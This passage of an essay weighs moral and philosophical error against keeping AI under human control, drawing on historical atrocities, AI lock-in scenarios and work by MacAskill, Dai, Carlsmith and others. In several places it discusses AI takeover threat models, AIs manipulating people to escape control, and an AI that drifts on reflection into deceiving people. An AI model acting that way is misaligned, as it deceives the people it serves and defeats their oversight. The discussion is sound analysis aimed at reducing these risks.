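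This complicates Williams's induction, which uses present values to judge the Romans and then concludes that present values are probably flawed. A weaker version avoids the problem by claiming only that Roman and modern views of slavery can't both be right, so at least one of these societies is badly mistaken about it.

### Attempts to count deaths due to ideology

One way to avoid relying on a few famous cases is to list every large atrocity and ask what caused each one. *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al., 2026), a study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and the discussion site LessWrong, tries to do this for mass killings since 1800. It defines ideological fanaticism by three features: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a good "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including violence.

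They found 116 events with more than 100,000 deaths each, totalling 266 million deaths. The ten worst account for 181 million. They judge that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten, including the killings under Hitler, Stalin and Mao and the Taiping Rebellion, a nineteenth-century Chinese civil war begun by a self-proclaimed messiah. The exceptions are the First World War and King Leopold II's rule in the Congo. They attribute 69 per cent of the deaths in events with more than 500,000 deaths (174 million of 253 million) to fanatical actors.

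Some of the 69 per cent of victims might have died even without fanaticism. The study's test for the ten worst atrocities is whether fanaticism was "at least among the handful of most important causal factors". If half the people killed by fanatical actors would have died anyway, in wars over land or power, fanaticism made the difference in only about 34 per cent of the deaths.

A commenter on LessWrong argues that just as many people would have been killed without ideology. In the commenter's view, the Mongols killed on a huge scale to build an empire, European colonisers would have fought and won for material reasons alone, and the main danger is a large imbalance of power. Althaus and colleagues reply that the values of the powerful matter more, since the United States was dominant after 1990 and wars between states were comparatively rare. They also think that the Holocaust, Stalin's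 Great Purge and China's Cultural Revolution would plausibly not have happened without fanaticism. The commenter agrees about the Purge, calling it useless and self-destructive. Wars of conquest are harder to classify because ideological and material motives usually lead to the same action.

Another dispute is about which deaths to count. Althaus and colleagues include only intentional killing, because they think it reveals most about what powerful people would do with better technology. This leaves out about 30 million deaths in the Great Leap famine and 25 to 30 million in famines in British India. One reader objected that selecting intentional killings and then finding fanaticism behind them is circular, but people also kill intentionally for territory or money. Adding both sets of famine deaths and attributing none of them to fanatics would lower the fanatics' share from 69 to about 56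 per cent, so this choice matters less than how one attributes causes.

Some readers also suspected a double standard that blames communism for the crimes of communist states but treats the crimes of liberal states as betrayals of liberalism. One example is the Indonesian massacres of 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and a million people with American encouragement. Althaus and colleagues blame them largely on fanatical anti-communism.

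Even a perfect count of this kind would not measure the harm done by mistaken ideas in general. Neither the judges who decided *Cooper v Stuart* and *Buck v. Bell* nor Canada's cod scientists were fanatics. The totals also depend so heavily on the ten worst events that reclassifying two or three of them could change the conclusion.

### Useful things that people refused

Most of the famous moral mistakes involve cruelty or neglect, but people can also do harm by refusing something useful because they think it is wrong. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for others. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what was at stake in three such cases.

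| Technology | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|
| Geoengineering (cooling the planet deliberately) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power, in countries that resist it | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during COVID-19 |

In a challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a trial vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease, which is quicker than waiting for them to catch it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that using such trials sooner could have produced COVID-19 vaccines a few months earlier. The first COVID-19 vaccine challenge trial came only after several vaccines had been approved. The number of lives this could have saved is very uncertain. AI Impacts' summary of the project, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, mentions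 only "many thousands" for a gain of more than a month, and an earlier approval would have saved fewer people if factories could not also have made the doses earlier.

The caution about these trials was partly a response to a real moral mistake. In the Tuskegee study, US government doctors deceived Black men who had syphilis and left them untreated for decades. In the 1940s, American researchers infected Guatemalan prisoners and psychiatric patients with syphilis and gonorrhoea. Since 1974, review boards have protected people from such treatment, but they have also slowed trials on volunteers who understand and accept the risk. If AI Impacts is right, the boards applied a correct rule too broadly, which is the opposite of the mistake Europeans made when they exempted only each other from slavery.

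Self-interest also affects refusals. As AI Impacts points out, a regulator who approves something harmful gets the blame, while one who delays something useful rarely does. An official may sincerely call a risk unethical when it is mainly a risk to his own career.

A refusal can also become harder to reverse. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper to build until about 1970, when public opposition and new rules began to raise costs. With fewer plants being built, engineers had less chance to learn how to make them cheap and safe. Opponents of geoengineering experiments object that the technology hasn't been shown to be safe, which is impossible without experiments. But geoengineering is the weakest of the three cases. Warming has not yet done enough harm to make it surprising that governments haven't used geoengineering, and they could still decide to.

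AI Impacts' main doubt is whether anyone was really tempted. Most of the benefits would have gone to the public, so companies may have held back because they expected little profit rather than because of ethical objections. Its list of cases not yet investigated also includes biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals, which most people are glad that governments restricted. The three cases show that moral caution can lead to deaths, but not that it usually does.

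### Caution and flexibility

If mistakes are possible in both directions, caution is not always safe. Williams gives the example of war, where a country may fight too often or may fail to rescue people from tyranny. He recommends faster intellectual progress, so that people find their mistakes sooner, and more flexible institutions, so that they can act on what they find. He warns against measures like the Corwin Amendment, which the U.S. Congress passed in 1861 to stop southern states from seceding. If the states had ratified it, the federal government could not have abolished slavery, and no later amendment could have changed that. He suggests that legislatures instead write laws that expire unless people with experience of them vote to keep them.

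*Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* objects that a flexible society can also adopt new mistakes quickly, and that constitutions are hard to amend partly to prevent this. In China in 1958, for example, Mao could change how the whole country farmed within months. Expiry dates are safer because they make it easier to drop a policy without making it easier to start one. But they cannot undo what officials do before a policy expires. Even if Virginia's sterilisation law had lapsed after five years, Carrie Buck would still have been unable to have children.

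## Whether philosophical error deserves priority alongside control of AI

Argument ended few of the mistakes in the earlier cases. China's leaders changed course after Mao died. The pogroms of 1349 left little trace on later politics in German cities that filled with newcomers. Slaves in Saint-Domingue freed themselves by revolt, and foreign armies brought down the government that ran Germany's sterilisation courts. The Xhosa stopped killing their cattle after the dead failed to rise.

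Advanced AI may remove all of these checks. If it does, powerful people's beliefs at the time, including mistaken ones, could shape the world for as long as civilisation lasts. Some writers therefore think that philosophical error deserves as much attention as *control of AI*, keeping AI systems under human direction so that they neither take power nor act against instructions. Others think control has to come first, because people who lose control of AI may never be able to correct their other mistakes.

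### How AI could remove the checks

In his 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that history has been so changeable partly because nobody had the means to control the distant future. He thinks those means could come from AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work people can).

Death is the simplest check on a ruler's power. MacAskill asks what would have happened if Stalin, in the 1950s, could have uploaded his mind or trained an AGI to imitate him closely. He could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers might not need to live forever, because they could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, store copies of the AGI in several places, and occasionally reload the original to check that later versions still interpret the text the same way. MacAskill compares this to consulting the ghosts of Madison and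 Hamilton instead of the Supreme Court. Such an enforcer might have let the Corwin Amendment protect slavery regardless of what later voters wanted.

New generations bring change because children don't fully share their parents' values. But most future minds may be AIs, whose preferences are chosen by their makers, and parents may eventually be able to choose some of their children's preferences too. A dictator who designed people to approve of him wouldn't need to spy on them. A well-meaning society could cause a similar problem by building its current morality into every new mind. Adults might also lock in their own beliefs. MacAskill imagines a zealot who chooses to be certain of his religion forever, and people who make their hatred of some opinion permanent because their neighbours expect it.

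Revolts succeed partly because soldiers and police can refuse orders, which AI soldiers might never do. If one country came to dominate the world, no foreign rival could force it to change, and MacAskill thinks a country could gain that dominance from a small lead at the start of very fast progress. Even without a dominant country, change might stop if defence became much easier than attack, because whoever first claimed a star system could keep it indefinitely. Rulers' plans would fail less often if they had excellent forecasts, and once people had discovered nearly every possible technology, no new invention would upset the existing order.

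Rulers wouldn't need all of this at once. MacAskill describes a government that secures its power for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, and then uses those to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government has a 90 per cent chance of lasting through each period. It has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years, but will almost certainly fall eventually. If it instead halves its risk of falling each period, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, it has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling. Permanence therefore depends on whether rulers can keep reducing their risk of losing power.

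Much of this is conjecture about machines that nobody has built. MacAskill admits that new weapons eventually overcame past advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches. His evidence that rulers would try to entrench themselves is better, because many have tried. Crusaders killed about 200,000 people to destroy Catharism, a Christian sect in southern France that had disappeared by 1350. Pol Pot's Khmer Rouge, another of his examples, fell to a Vietnamese invasion within four years, but a future regime like it might have no neighbour strong enough to invade.

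Most of these methods work only if AI does what its owners want. Progress on controlling AI would therefore make deliberate lock-in easier, unless something also limits who controls it.

### Feedback between models and users

People might also entrench a false belief without meaning to. Companies train language models on what people write, and people then take advice from the models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this loop could make a whole population confident of something false.

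Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, who are all trying to estimate the same number. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements. The AI learns from people's stated beliefs and gives each person's confidence a weight of λ₁. People in turn give the AI's confidence a weight of λ₂, and treat it as an independent source although it is partly repeating what they told it. If each person starts with confidence h, what comes back to each of them after a round trip through the AI is

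(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ × h.

When (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is below 1, old confidence fades and new measurements correct the group. When it is above 1, old confidence grows exponentially while new evidence comes in at a steady rate, so new evidence soon has almost no effect. At 1.1, the original confidence grows about 117-fold in fifty round trips. In a group of a hundred people, the product exceeds 1 if both weights are slightly above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues prove that when the product is above 1, the group has no chance of settling on the true value.

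The theorem rules out only perfect accuracy, so it is less alarming than it sounds. If a hundred people make independent errors, their early average is probably close to the truth, and the group will get stuck near the truth. The loop does far more damage when everyone starts with the same error. Something like this happened when one eminent geneticist after another relied on Goddard's family trees of the feebleminded.

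Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. One topic was whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had betrayed her own ideals by not retiring in time. Another copy played an expert, but it learned its views from the group and sent back a summary of them. Opinions on Ginsburg began in two opposed camps, with an average near 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds, nearly all were around 0.9. Opinions on the other three topics also gathered near one end of the scale. But these were language models told to trust an expert, and they received no new evidence, so the result may be weak evidence about people.

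The third test used 837,989 real conversations, collected over about a year, from a website that gave access to ChatGPT. The researchers extracted the concepts in them and measured how varied they were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, all six measures fell after updates, but only two of these changes were statistically significant.

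Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and do not know why the drops occurred. Something else may have changed on the same dates. Conversation can also narrow without beliefs becoming false, since people may converge on the truth or find the same uses for a product. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and companies have replaced them several times since. The study makes a feedback loop plausible, but it gives little reason to think that one has permanently fixed anyone's beliefs.

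### Dai's argument from philosophical difficulty

People might also build wrong answers into AI because they don't know the right ones. The best-known version of this worry is in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) by Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography. Dai starts from the premise that a good long-term future requires correct answers to many philosophical questions that people find very hard. He then lists the ways he knows of that AI could still turn out well, and doubts all of them.

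| How it could turn out well | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| People solve the important problems first and program in the answers | Philosophers have disagreed about many of them for centuries |
| People work out how philosophical reasoning works (*metaphilosophy*) and program that in | This is an unsolved philosophical problem too |
| AI learns philosophical reasoning from people | Nobody can easily check whether it has learned to reason well |
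| Everyone halts technology before settling space and reflects, perhaps for thousands of years | Competing countries and companies would all have to agree |
| AIs accept correction from their users, and enough users care about philosophy | AIs may corrupt the users' values, or ignorance may cause a disaster first |

Dai doesn't claim that the list is complete. One reader of *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* called it an argument from lack of imagination, and pointed out that physicists built an extremely accurate theory of electromagnetism without ever making its mathematics fully consistent. AI researchers might likewise succeed without solving the philosophy. Dai answered that a long search that finds only difficult approaches is evidence that the problem is hard. That seems right, though the evidence is weaker when few people have searched.

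Another reader, William_S, asked how good the future has to be. The best possible future might require answers to deep questions, while a pretty good one might not. Dai agreed that people could get lucky this way but thought it unwise to count on that.

In 2025 Dai added a distinction between safety problems that company leaders and politicians can see and those they can't. He reasoned that leaders probably won't release an AI while they can see an unsolved problem, but will release one with problems they don't notice. Solving a visible problem may then only bring the release forward and leave less time for the hidden ones, so helping leaders see a hidden problem can be worth almost as much as solving it. His list in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* includes the risks that AI manipulates people and that power over AI corrupts whoever has it. He also suggests persuading leaders that there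 are probably serious problems neither they nor their advisers can see.

The historical cases count against one step in Dai's argument, the assumption that leaders hold back when they see an unsolved problem. Canada's fisheries minister allowed nearly twice the cod catch that the conservation target permitted, and Lord Glenelg rejected Aboriginal ownership because he could see what it would do to colonists' titles. If leaders often go ahead despite seeing a problem, work on visible problems is worth more than Dai suggests, and making hidden problems visible is worth less.

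### The survival and flourishing sum

The *Better Futures* series compares the two priorities by calculating the expected value of the future as S × F. S is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, for example through extinction or an AI takeover. F is the value of the future if people avoid that loss, as a share of the best future they could feasibly reach. MacAskill puts S above 0.8 and F below 0.1, and uses 0.8 and 0.1 as an illustration.

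At S = 0.8 and F = 0.1 the expected value is 0.08. Certain survival would raise it to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. A perfect future given survival would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. In general the ratio of the two gains is

S(1 − F) / F(1 − S).

MacAskill's other figures are also correct. The ratio is 361 when S is 0.95 and F is 0.05, and 9,801 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. If S is 0.8, raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would be worth as much as making survival certain, because 0.8 × 0.125 and 1 × 0.1 both equal 0.1. From the same starting point, adding a percentage point to F is worth eight times as much as adding one to S.

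The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on F.

| | F = 0.1 | F = 0.5 | F = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| S = 0.8 | 36 | 4 | 0.4 |
| S = 0.95 | 171 | 19 | 2.1 |

F is a guess, and it depends on a very demanding standard. The series defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. MacAskill thinks a society like ours without its obvious flaws might still fall far short of that. Someone content with William_S's pretty good future could reasonably set F at 0.5 or more, which would remove most of the case for flourishing. MacAskill and Moorhouse defend a low F by arguing that the best futures are a narrow target that people are unlikely to aim at. But moral philosophy has not settled how much better the best future is than a merely pleasant one.

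The calculation also leaves out *tractability*, or how much difference extra work would make. If a certain budget could raise the chance of survival from 80 to 82 per cent, spending it on flourishing would do equally well if it raised F from 10 to 10.25 per cent. Nobody knows how to produce that increase, small as it looks, or how to tell whether it has happened. MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his view, and concludes only that the two kinds of work are "in the same ballpark".

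The priority also depends on timing, because an AI takeover in five years would end people's chance to improve the future, while some of the philosophy could wait. When MacAskill wrote in August 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave AGI a 77 per cent chance of arriving by 2045. In November 2026 Tom Davidson of Forethought described a recent shift towards shorter forecasts. An earlier arrival would make control more urgent, but it would also bring forward any decisions that AI would make permanent.

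Nor does the ratio compare philosophical error with loss of control. The flourishing side includes everything else that could spoil the future, such as selfishness and dictatorship, and the survival side includes dangers unrelated to AI. If philosophical error made up a quarter of the first gap and AI takeover three-quarters of the second, the ratio would fall from 36 to 12. (These shares are invented.)

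MacAskill points out that fear of AI takeover also rests on a moral judgement. An AI that disempowered humanity would probably build its own civilisation. To call that a disaster for the distant future, people have to believe that its values would be worse than ours. Most people would say so with some confidence, but then they can't also say that comparing the values of possible future societies is hopeless.

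### Leaving the philosophy to AI

The most natural reply to Dai, which the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made in 2019, is that people should make AI safe first and then ask it for help. Shah expected AIs that accept correction to work well enough, as long as some of their overseers cared about philosophy and knew that their own values could drift. Such an AI could wait before raising any subject that might corrupt its overseers.

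Dai had two main answers. First, companies compete for customers, so AIs will tend to serve whatever users want, and many users won't be careful. Second, if nobody understands philosophical reasoning by the time AI reaches human level, nobody will be able to tell whether its philosophical help is real, because philosophy has nothing like the experiments that expose bad ideas in technology. Shah replied that AIs might improve at technology and philosophy together, since developers train them on human writing, including a lot of philosophy, but neither persuaded the other.

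In January 2026 Joe Carlsmith took a position between the two in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, which describes philosophy as partly a way to extend familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. AIs will have to do this constantly. For example, people have a rough idea of what honesty requires from a friend or a salesman, but little idea of what it requires from a machine that can predict how they will react to every possible sentence. So the AI must be able to reason as people would on reflection, and also be disposed to reason that way. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but does not write on its behalf, expects the ability to arrive as AI improves. He worries more about the disposition, because an AI could know exactly how people would want it to extend a concept and still extend it differently.

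Carlsmith denies that people have to answer every deep question now. Societies get philosophical questions wrong all the time and carry on, and it takes no subtle philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives. He considers an error existential only if it sends people down the wrong path more permanently.

His main example is manipulation. Most people would consider systematic manipulation by AIs a catastrophe, but philosophers can't say exactly where persuasion becomes manipulation. A very capable AI often couldn't just ask people for approval, because the case might be too complicated to explain or there might not be time. And if the AI could predict that one wording would get a yes and another a no, its choice of wording would decide the answer. People could put off many hard questions until safe AIs can help with them, but this one comes up as soon as they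 start relying on that help.

Bentham's Bulldog, the pen name of the blogger Matthew Adelstein, is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?* He gives about 60 per cent odds that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Even if AIs fall short, he thinks they will probably get closer than people do. Evolution selected people for survival, not philosophy, yet they can do some philosophy, so general intelligence might give AI the same ability without any special effort.

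He also describes two deliberate methods. In the first, human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, those AIs grade a better generation, and so on. This relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. In the second, which comes from Carl Shulman, developers would train several AIs with different rules of reasoning, for instance giving more or less weight to intuition. They would see which AIs did best on questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics and forecasting, and then trust those AIs on questions whose answers can't be checked.

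Both methods have historical counterexamples. If professors at Harvard and Cambridge had graded the philosophy of AIs in 1917, they might well have given high marks to a careful case for sterilising the feebleminded. R. A. Fisher, one of the best statisticians ever, would have passed Shulman's test easily, yet he defended the Nazis' motives even after the war. Adelstein concedes that good reasoning may not be enough for someone who starts from bad intuitions. In a Forethought interview with Adelstein, Fin Moorhouse doubted that successive rounds of grading would work as well as the plan needs them to. The claim that nobody should own a slave would have sounded weird to most Europeans in 1700, and the two also discussed how developers who reject "weird" moral conclusions could lock in something mediocre.

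### Whether reflection leads to agreement

All these plans are safer if different people and AIs would reach similar conclusions after enough thought. Adelstein recommends trusting AIs where independent methods agree. He expects what is objectively good and what people would want on reflection to turn out the same, though he doesn't think intelligence alone guarantees good values. Carlsmith suspects there may be no single correct way to extend our moral concepts, which is why he wants AI to do "human-like" philosophy. He accepts that different people might reach different answers after reflection.

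History offers only weak evidence that moral views converge. Nearly every country now rejects slavery, but the rejection spread in one connected wave, partly by force. American slaveholders could make their principles fit their judgements about particular cases and still keep all their slaves. Agreement among AIs would also be weak evidence if they had all learned from the same writing, just as agreement among the geneticists who trusted Goddard was.

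Some writers want people to reflect before making any permanent choice. *For A Deep Reflection* (2026) presents this as a modest idea, arguing that a decision that will affect billions of years deserves careful thought and that AI may soon make much better thought possible. Stefan Torges of Forethought doubts that this reflection will be quick, arguing in *How long is the long reflection?* (November 2026) that AI can speed up learning but "cannot speed up becoming".

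Torges explains in the Forethought essay why a person couldn't skip years of reflection by having an AI predict what she would conclude. Hearing the prediction could change her decision. If only one prediction would stay true after she heard it, either she would have decided that way regardless or the prediction pushed her into it. If she is contrary enough, no prediction would stay true. If several would stay true, the AI chooses her decision by choosing which one to tell her. Predictions could still be useful as arguments to consider, but she would have to judge them herself.

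### Moral error about digital minds

People might soon make a permanent mistake about the moral status of AI systems. If some future AIs can suffer or have interests of their own, people may create and own them in enormous numbers. Anderson's point about victims who cannot protest applies especially here, because developers could train these AIs to say they are content. Enslaved people ran away and testified, which made it harder to believe the planters. An AI's testimony would be poor evidence either way, since its developers could have chosen what it says.

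People could also err by granting digital minds rights they don't deserve. In the Forethought interview, Adelstein discusses the possibility that digital minds will vastly outnumber humans. If they deserve political rights, ordinary democratic principles seem to imply that they should hold most of the power, and denying them those rights would repeat slavery. If they don't, giving them votes would voluntarily hand control of the future to machines that aren't conscious, and humans might not be able to take it back.

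Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should give most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values change as they consider moral arguments. He objects to locking in present human values, and he is right that people in almost any past century would have locked in something terrible. But a handover is also a commitment, and he and Moorhouse discuss whether people should be able to reverse it. Carlsmith mentions an AI that begins by valuing honesty, decides on reflection that other things matter more, and starts to deceive people. Moral reflection can therefore make an AI's values worse as well as better, and if people can't take power back, they are relying on getting the first version right.

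### Whether the problems are too hard

Dai himself gives a strong argument against making this work a priority. He writes in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take decades. He also worries that a movement to solve such problems would attract people whose income and status depend on believing they have good solutions. Song Jian's population group shows how much harm confident experts can do with a theory that leaders want to hear.

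Dai's preferred answer is to slow AI down. An opponent objected that a pause would do far more good later, once AI can help with the research. Dai asked why there should be only one pause. An early pause could set a precedent and build the institutions for later ones, and researchers could use it to make the next AIs better at philosophy. This is reasonable if governments can agree to pause at all, but then the priority is to win that agreement, and philosophers may have little advantage there.

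In *Three types of automated alignment work* (November 2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought separates experiments, which AIs will soon be able to run in bulk, from conceptual research into what people should want from AI and how to measure it. Experiments can keep people from "losing" while they build AIs good enough at conceptual research for people to "win". He guesses that most of the danger of losing control comes late, when AIs can do well even at tasks with no checkable answer. Those AIs could plan a takeover, but they could also do the missing conceptual work, so a modest head start for that work might matter a lot. He is unsure, and recommends putting some resources into each.

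### What history adds to the case

Terra nullius is the best historical argument for working on philosophical questions early. Officials acted on a wrong theory of property when few people yet owned land under it, and within fifty years Glenelg thought correcting the mistake would ruin every landowner. Governments may soon decide who owns resources in space or whether an AI can own property, and people will come to rely on those decisions just as quickly. A little good philosophical work before governments grant the first rights could therefore be more useful than a lot of it afterwards.

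The Great Leap Forward supports MacAskill's fear of concentrated power. Mao could impose one theory of farming on the whole country and punish anyone who reported that it was failing. A world government with obedient AI could do the same everywhere. Eugenics shows that expertise and sincerity are poor protection against error, since some of the best scientists of the time helped argue for sterilisation.

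But in most of these cases, self-interest and power did more damage than mistaken theory. In China's famine, rigid grain quotas killed far more people than the war on sparrows. Many advocates of sterilisation didn't care whether feeblemindedness was hereditary. King knew that the land he governed belonged to others, and Charles V accepted much of Las Casas's argument but could not make the colonists obey. Better philosophy would have done little to stop people who knew they were doing wrong and profited from it. If the future resembles these cases, a large part of MacAskill's missing 90 per cent depends more on who holds power than on unsolved problems in ethics.

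The cases also show what losing control is like. The Xhosa and the Aboriginal peoples of Australia lost their land to a stronger society with different aims, not because they reasoned badly about property, and being right did not get it back. The British were at least open to moral argument, and after two centuries some of their successors returned part of the land. An AI that had taken power might never respond to moral argument. This is only an analogy, since no past case involved such an AI, but it suggests that people should secure control of AI first if they have to choose between that and correcting philosophical errors.

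The evidence justifies giving philosophical work some priority, though less than the ratio of 36 implies. This work is most useful on questions that people will have to answer soon and may not be able to revisit, such as those about manipulation, the status of digital minds and the first rules for space. Most other deep questions can wait, as long as nobody gains the power to settle them permanently.

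### Measures that serve both aims

Keeping options open helps whether philosophical error or loss of control over AI turns out to be the greater danger. MacAskill wants to aim for *viatopia*, a society that has not chosen its final form but is in a good position to choose well, because many moral views can flourish in it and it makes its major decisions thoughtfully. His proposals for getting there include preventing dictatorship after AGI and making commitments explicitly temporary. For instance, a government could lease an asteroid's resources for twenty years instead of granting them forever. Land grants had lasting effects in Australia, where native title survived mainly on land that the Crown had never granted.

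Protecting dissent also helps both to keep AI under control and to catch philosophical errors. If employees can safely report that an AI has disobeyed instructions, loss of control becomes less likely. They can also report that their company is teaching it to manipulate customers or to favour its chief executive. In China, by contrast, the party's treatment of Peng Dehuai taught officials to keep quiet about the famine. Having several AI systems with different training would also help, because people could compare their answers and no single error would reach everyone. Research into manipulation serves both aims too, since an AI could manipulate people either to escape control or to distort their values.

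Some measures that help control AI also make lock-in more likely. Mass surveillance might stop a terrorist from using AI to build a biological weapon, but it would also help a government stay in power forever. Shah hoped that most power would stay with the people overseeing AI, so that careless users could do only limited harm, but he agreed with Dai that this much power could corrupt the overseers. Legislators could require any such powers to expire, but somebody outside the government would need enough independent strength to enforce this.
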